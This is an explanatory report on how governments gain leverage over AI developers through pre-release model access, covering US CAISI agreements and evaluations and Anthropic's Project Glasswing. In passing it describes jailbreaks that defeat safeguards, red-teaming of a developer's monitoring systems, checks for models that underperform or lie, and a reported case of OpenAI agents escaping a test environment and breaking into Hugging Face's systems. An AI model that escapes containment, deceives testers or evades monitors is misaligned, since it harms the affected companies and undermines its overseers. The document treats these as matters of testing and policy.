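# Pre-release access to AI models as a source of government leverage over developers

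## What pre-release access is and how it gives a state leverage

Pre-release access means that an outsider can use or inspect an AI model before the developer makes it generally available. The recipients are government testing centres, private evaluators, security agencies and companies that want to use the model. Most disputes over this access concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading developers of frontier models.

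Developers started offering pre-release access themselves. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with partners so that people would have time to study it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces developments from that precedent to 2026. Governments later wanted early access too. In June 2026 a US executive order set out a voluntary scheme under which the federal government sees some models before any other outsider does.

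Leverage is the ability to change what a developer does by granting, delaying, conditioning or withholding something it needs. Early access gives a government leverage once the developer believes that its launch date, its choice of customers or its ability to avoid trouble with officials depends on providing that access, even if no law requires it. Without that belief, the developer has the leverage, because it owns the model and can refuse.

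### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Engineers save copies along the way. They also keep versions without safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks) to see what the model can do. Staff test the model, start using it in their own work, perhaps offer a preview to a few customers, and finally put it on general sale.

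Anthropic described these steps in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early signs in training worried the company enough that it held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. Outside groups, including some government bodies, tested the model on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on manipulation and on loss of control. Anthropic then gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work and held back general release. Anthropic sold a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for everybody, had extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, had some of those safeguards lifted.

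Outsiders can therefore get access during training, in the weeks of testing before a launch, or in a limited preview, but rarely during the period of in-house use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers already use their strongest models to write code, generate training data and do AI research, with little outside oversight. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone through a period of in-house use. A government whose only leverage is over the release date has no leverage over this stage, however early it sees the finished model.

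### How deep the access goes

"Access" can mean anything from a login to a copy of the model's internals. The sequence below largely follows the classification in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

With ordinary queries, a tester types requests and reads the answers, much as a customer would. This is enough to find many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It is a poor guide to what the model could do without those safeguards, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model had the ability. Testers also can't try every possible prompt, so the results depend heavily on their skill.

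A version with reduced safeguards removes much of that ambiguity. The tester can estimate the upper limit of a dangerous ability and, by comparing the two versions, how much protection the safeguards add. Developers often supply such versions to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Executive Gov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

The model's reasoning text is what it writes while working towards an answer. Reading it helps testers distinguish real inability from refusal or apparent underperformance. Testers also sometimes find dangerous plans there that are missing from the final answer.

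Internal documents cover the training data, the design of the filters and the developer's own test results. They let a tester check the company's claims, but developers may choose to share very little. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. With fuller access, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

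The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. A tester who can work with them directly can watch the model's internal activity, retrain it, and bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal. Testers can do much of this through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The benefit of seeing a model's internals depends on what an auditor is testing for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. For measuring unfair treatment of two groups, more queries and more computing power helped more than seeing the internals. For catching a developer that passes off a false answer as the model's real one, seeing the internals was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, some access to the internals helped a great deal, but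 further access added little. Only the lie-detection test used large models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. The results still suggest that officials who ask for a model's weights should be able to name the test that needs them.

Time limits what testers can do. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have but can seldom build new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer and deeper access takes more of the developer's staff time, increases the risk of leaks and may delay the launch.

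### Who gets in, and why early

RUSI separates recipients into three groups. Evaluators test the model to give assurance about it, and early access lets them report faults while the developer can still fix them easily. Companies, especially those that run important software, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They also learn to work with it before their competitors can, which has commercial value apart from security. Agencies want to know what hostile states and criminals will soon be able to do. An intelligence service could also use the head start to break into systems itself, since the same skills serve attack and defence.

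The main security argument for early access is that it lets defenders fix flaws in widely used software before attackers can use the model to find them. Without it, both groups get the model on the same day, and defenders are slower because they have to write, test and distribute a repair. In about a month of tests, Claude Mythos Preview found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years and that developers have now patched. Early testing also strengthens safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers, working with unreleased filters from Anthropic and OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks and other ways round them, and the companies used these findings to improve their defences.

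This is a good argument, and critics of the US government's conduct largely accept it, but it has limits. When Anthropic announced the Mythos findings, 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so a few weeks' lead protects only the systems whose owners act fast. RUSI adds that attention to frontier models can draw effort away from basic measures such as proper authentication, and that freely downloadable models are closing the gap with frontier ones. The argument also doesn't settle who should choose the defenders, since the patches would work equally well whether a developer, a government or an independent body managed the early access.

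### Four ways access becomes leverage

The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, has warned that a government can extract concessions from a developer if it controls whether the developer can earn revenue from a model. A government can do this in at least four ways.

Timing is the simplest source of leverage. Under the June 2026 order, a developer gives the government access to a qualifying model 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations chosen to use it ahead of general release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes press reports that the original proposal was 90 days. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last. An official who wants something from a developer can therefore apply pressure by delaying a release, without refusing it.

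The order also has developers "collaborate" with the government in selecting the trusted partners that receive access, but it sets no criteria for the selection. In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had gone further and was dictating which companies could use new models, while a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) includes both accounts. Whichever is right, officials with a say over the list can grant access as a favour, which gives them some leverage over the companies that hope to be on it. Those companies are often the developer's best customers.

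Control over what is published is a less visible source of leverage. A developer benefits from a good official verdict and has trouble answering a bad one that it cannot quote. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 after a government-ordered suspension, it told customers that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", a useful endorsement that reached the public through the company. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in September the White House had still not released the testing framework it completed in August. Without published rules or results, a developer cannot easily show that officials treated it worse than a rival.

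The threat of other government powers adds to this leverage. A government that buys software, grants export licences and labels companies as security risks can use those powers to punish a refusal without giving the refusal as the reason. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market on 12 June 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls those controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the government expanded early access, staff to work beside its testers, computing power, and threat reports before publication. The company presented these partly as a continuation of earlier work, and the announcement does not show that anyone demanded them. The timing is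 consistent with government pressure, but the company may also have wanted to avoid another misunderstanding.

RUSI argues that without a shared standard, each developer negotiates alone, and that a company already in trouble with the government is in a weak position to refuse. This can lead to informal licensing, where a developer in practice needs official consent to release a model even though no law requires it.

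### What access is worth to a developer: an invented example

Suppose a developer earns $20 million a day from its newest model. An 18-day suspension, the length of the export controls on Fable 5, would cost it $360 million. The developer puts the chance of a suspension at 20% if it refuses to give the government early access and at 5% if it agrees. Its expected loss is $72 million if it refuses (0.20 × 360) and $18 million if it agrees (0.05 × 360). Granting access is therefore worth up to $54 million to the developer, even if no law requires it.

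The developer has to weigh that benefit against the cost of delay. If testing holds up the launch by ten days and most customers just buy ten days later, the permanent loss might be only $20 million, which still leaves the developer $34 million ahead. But if a rival launches during those ten days and takes customers worth another $60 million, agreeing leaves the developer $26 million worse off than refusing. On these numbers, it should refuse if it thinks the chance of such a launch is above about 57% (34 ÷ 60). A rival can also make access more valuable. If the risk is that a rival would launch during a suspension, raising the cost of the suspension to $600 million, access is worth 0.15 × 600 = $90 million before subtracting the cost of delay.

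The value of access depends on the gap between the 20% risk of suspension if a developer refuses and the 5% risk if it agrees. Officials can widen that gap without improving their tests. If one well-publicised punishment persuades developers that refusal carries a 50% risk, the value of access rises to 0.45 × 360 = $162 million. But the gap can also exist because testers find a flaw and the developer repairs it, removing the reason for a suspension. An observer who sees only that the developer volunteered cannot tell whether the gap came from fear of punishment or from useful testing.

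### When the tester depends on the developer

When a developer can refuse testing without risk, the tester is the weaker party. UK AISI was in this position in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the *Financial Times*, as relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Legal powers do not entirely solve the problem. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models precisely because it is a regulator.

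A tester in this position has reason to keep the developer friendly by accepting narrow questions or wording its findings gently. The developer can also set the terms of access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

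## The US government's testing centre and its agreements with developers

CAISI has no legal power to demand a model from anyone. It gets access to models before release through agreements that companies signed voluntarily, so its influence depends on the terms of those agreements and on what other parts of the government do with its findings.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded after its 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute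 Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of his statement, on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page, described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre kept testing models, although many had expected it to switch from safety to accelerating AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using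 the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. The centre did not explain in the announcement which terms had changed.

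### What the agreements provide

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest official account of the current terms. The centre may evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. The two sides share information, and the government hopes its findings will lead to "voluntary product improvements". Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

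Neither this announcement nor the one from 2024 mentions a veto over releases or a duty to publish results. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, adds that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to the centre. A developer that receives a bad result can therefore release its model anyway, unless an official with other powers steps in.

The texts of the agreements do not appear to be public, and NIST's releases only summarise them. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department had removed its own summary from its website within a week of the May announcement. The old link first led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered questions about the deletion. TNW's *The US Commerce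 Department deletes website details* reported that the centre's site had general information about its programme but not the specifics from the deleted page.

NIST had put out its own release, so the deletion did little to hide the agreements' existence. The missing contract terms matter more, because outsiders cannot look up how long testers get with a model, what happens if the company delivers it late, or whether the company can object to publication. So when the centre says nothing about a model, it is hard to tell whether the agreement requires silence or officials have ordered it.

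### How a test runs

The developer gives the centre a model, often with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST does not describe those tests, but the obvious benefit is that officials can use secret material, such as information about weapons, without showing it to the company.

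Much of the remaining work uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The centre has explained its method most fully in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Staff ran the model on cloud servers with the settings its developer recommended. To check their setup, they first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores. For tasks that take many steps, they ran each model in the same simple agent program, which lets a model use tools and act on the results, and set the same limit on how much text each could read and write.

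The centre then combines the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. Staff estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, giving each subject area equal weight. They then convert ability into points, with each extra 200 points roughly tripling the odds of success.

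DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The single score makes models easy to compare, but it depends on which benchmarks the centre chooses. The centre limited that problem by committing to its overall set of benchmarks before it had the results.

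After a test, the developer can use the findings to fix its model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. NIST (2025) reported on these fixes but referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details.

### Three published evaluations

The DeepSeek evaluation, from May 2026, is a good example of what an official tester can add. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. The centre tested it on nine benchmarks in five areas and concluded that it was about eight months behind, close to OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap was widest on tests that the public, and probably DeepSeek, had not seen:

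| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Built by CAISI, not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

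On the public science and mathematics tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro almost matched or beat Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, it was 16 percentage points behind. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, or the answers may leak into the training data, or V4 Pro may lack the skill that PortBench measures. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in any case a buyer who relied on the developer's choice of tests would have overrated the model. The centre also found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

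In July the centre and UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot was due to release its weights. The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model at hacking. It never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models in the comparison reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

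The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result supports only the conclusion that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once someone has given it a way in. The testers called their work preliminary and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

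The centre separately assessed GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, that month. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with, but it seemed better at resisting jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That resistance has limited value, because anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get round the safeguards. The full report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

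### American and Chinese models in the public record

The centre has done more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. Only a handful of results are public, and nearly all of the recent ones are about Chinese models. The centre's posts on the NIST website include a joint pre-release test with the British institute from before the 2025 renaming, so the government has published such work in the past. The assessments the centre has posted since June 2026 cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models.

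American models still appear in these reports for comparison. In May the centre published scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name, and in July it named older American models when it assessed GLM-5.2. But in the text on Kimi K3, it gave results for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. It had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the results show roughly how well the best American systems can hack but not how well their safeguards work, which matters more to anyone deciding whether a release was safe.

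The public has to rely on what the companies choose to report about the centre's findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the American centre. The American centre may have found nothing that UK AISI had missed, or it may have passed on findings that nobody published. Outsiders can't tell which.

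The imbalance has ordinary causes. The centre can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it learns about unreleased American models from companies that could stop cooperating. A harsh public report on Kimi K3 doesn't put that cooperation at risk. Publishing on Chinese models also suits American commercial interests. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the centre's work on DeepSeek because it helps businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The published reports don't look slanted, since they include findings favourable to the Chinese companies. But a tester that publishes mostly on its own country's competitors will struggle to persuade foreigners that it is neutral, however careful each report is.

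### The instruction to stop public reports

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order, which gave security agencies the lead in testing. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue its internal testing and its work with other agencies.

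White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", without confirming or denying the instruction. No written version of the instruction has come to light. Two members of Congress took the matter up. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports.

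The centre's website does not fully support the Associated Press's November report, carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Since June it has posted, besides the three assessments of Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. These posts are consistent with a narrower ban on publishing results about American models. It is still hard to tell how much the instruction changed, because the centre had published little about unreleased American models in the year before it.

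Reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. The AI Action Plan told the centre to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. Khanna (2026) complained that such findings had disappeared from the centre's latest evaluations. The June instruction can't fully explain this, because the centre's online report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1 May, already covered only ability and cost.

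#### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some of what the centre learns should stay secret. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it, and so is a description of how a model broke into a particular kind of system. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, as the DeepSeek results suggest. Companies will also hesitate to share versions of their models that lack safeguards if they expect the government to publish their trade secrets. Budd (2026) accepted much of the security case, mentioning the theft of American technology and attempts by hostile states to corrupt models. He still asked for the centre's research to be published "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and developers.

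The Kimi K3 assessment stays within those limits and still gives the number of tasks, average results, margins of error and the main weaknesses of the test. It publishes no exploits. ExploitBench is public, so another laboratory can repeat that part. A similar summary for an American model would reveal little to an attacker, at least once the model was on sale and the developer had fixed the flaws. The remaining objection is that hostile states can learn from even a summary which model to steal or misuse. That is a reason to publish some hacking scores later or less precisely, and perhaps explains the missing names in the Kimi K3 report. It is a much weaker reason to withhold which safeguards the centre tested and for how long.

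Without such a summary, outsiders can't tell whether the testers had enough time, whether a low score reflects a weak model or a clumsy setup, or whether two companies faced the same standard. The centre has made this case itself in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it sought comments on draft guidance meant to make AI evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Secrecy also affects the bargaining described earlier, because officials who alone know a result can describe it as they like to a developer or the press. No public evidence shows that anyone has misrepresented the centre's findings, but a misrepresentation would be hard to detect under the present rules.

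### Directors and reporting lines

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, and removed him after four days. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened and people attributed the decision partly to its hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A Commerce Department spokesman did not address this in a statement to The Daily Signal, quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). He announced that Chris Fall would be the director and praised his scientific leadership.

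One could reasonably object to a director who comes straight from a company that the centre tests. If the department had given that reason, it could have dealt with the problem by keeping Burns away from Anthropic's models. Khanna was still asking for an explanation in August. If the reported motive is right, researchers at Anthropic learned that they could lose a public job over their employer's quarrel with the government.

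Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had ousted him. The department confirmed only the resignation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

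Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving towards the White House. On 12 October the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources inside the administration, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would be transferred to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters summarised the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which makes the move look less hostile.

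The Associated Press account in November differs slightly. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about this and instead issued a statement promoting the president's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. The two accounts are compatible, but no document has been produced to support either, and an informal arrangement may not generate one.

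Critics told the agency that the change could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The second argument deserves some weight, because the centre may do more good if its findings reach the people in charge. Transformer judged that the centre played only a marginal part in the decision to impose export controls on Fable 5, although it seems to have tested the model days before.

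The centre never had much formal independence, since the commerce secretary answers to the president and no statute sets out the centre's duties. It did have some distance from day-to-day politics and a parent agency known for careful measurement. The new arrangement reduces that distance and gives Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the public reports, a say over the people who write them. None of the reports includes an example of the White House changing a test result, so the concern is about what it could now do unseen.

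The centre's small budget adds to its dependence. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, of which $10 million came from Congress and the rest from a government technology fund. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. A bill before the House of Representatives in the summer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Legal status would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its recommendations.

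## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer chooses who sees a model first

CAISI was testing Mythos Preview before Anthropic had acknowledged the model existed, according to a Politico story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef*. But Anthropic decided who else could use it. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model, said it had no plans to release it generally, and offered it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Before the end of April the White House was objecting to Anthropic's plan to add more organisations.

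### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic worried most about the model's skill at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this concern one of the company's primary motives for the limited release. Earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They had the models try to build working exploits from known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web code. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. They also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded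 the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

The search for new flaws needed little human skill. Staff put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short prompt essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. Different copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

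The model's hacking ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking, so Anthropic expected other developers to reach it soon. The company also believed that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse, and it planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first.

These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own model. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" in his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks readers to trust data it won't release. Outside testing supports the narrower claim that Mythos is better at carrying out attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement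 on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, compared results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development. Even if Schneier is right about finding flaws, Anthropic could have had good reason to hold back a model that was so much better at exploiting them.

The British testers also found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. A general release would therefore be less dangerous for a large bank than for a hospital running old software.

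### What the partners received and what they owed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, names eleven partners: four big technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business), the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The announcement gives no criteria for selection beyond the importance of the systems these organisations look after.

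The partners initially paid little or nothing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD search, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. In return, they were to use the model for defensive work and share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

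The terms at first limited what partners could tell outsiders about their findings. Anthropic relaxed them in May so that important information could reach people outside the programme, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Partners could now share findings at their own discretion. One expert quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) asked how anyone would know which outsiders had the same flaw, and noted that no law or industry convention set out how partners should use that discretion.

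Anthropic's promised report, the *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, came early, on 22 May. It reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Progress was slower in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the repair work. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of these projects, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. This backlog is the best evidence for giving defenders a head start, because the maintainers would have had even less time if attackers had received the model in April.

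On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. This time Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave as its criterion that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. It says that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements. These mattered because a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day of the April announcement, according to Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the matter and documents it had seen.

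### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its rival programme, Daybreak, in May, building on an earlier scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes three levels of access. Anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5. Security professionals who proved their identity and purpose got a version that refused fewer requests. A still more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. Trusted Access for Cyber already covered thousands of people and organisations.

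OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its scheme relied more on applications and checks than on a list of invited companies, but OpenAI still set the checks and kept the strongest version for a smaller group. OpenAI's June expansion, *Daybreak* (2026), let about 30 security firms build the less restricted GPT-5.5 into products for their customers, who would benefit from the model without direct access to it. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes.

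Anthropic moved closer to this design in October, when it opened three levels of access that security teams could apply for and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### What a head start is worth

Several of the first Glasswing partners had other dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Amazon, Google and Broadcom had deals to supply Anthropic with computing capacity, and Amazon and Google are also large investors in the company. Anthropic included some rivals, although OpenAI was not among the named partners. Google develops competing frontier models, and CX Today describes Microsoft as a direct competitor in AI infrastructure for businesses. Nothing in the announcements shows that business ties influenced the choice, and any list of companies that make the most widely used software would include most of these partners.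 But without a published selection method, Anthropic will find it hard to prove that it ignored those ties.

When a partner such as Microsoft or Apple patches a flaw, all its customers are safer, including those that compete with it. But the partner keeps most of the benefit of learning to build products with the model. A security vendor can develop a better scanner, train its staff and sign up customers while its competitors wait for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

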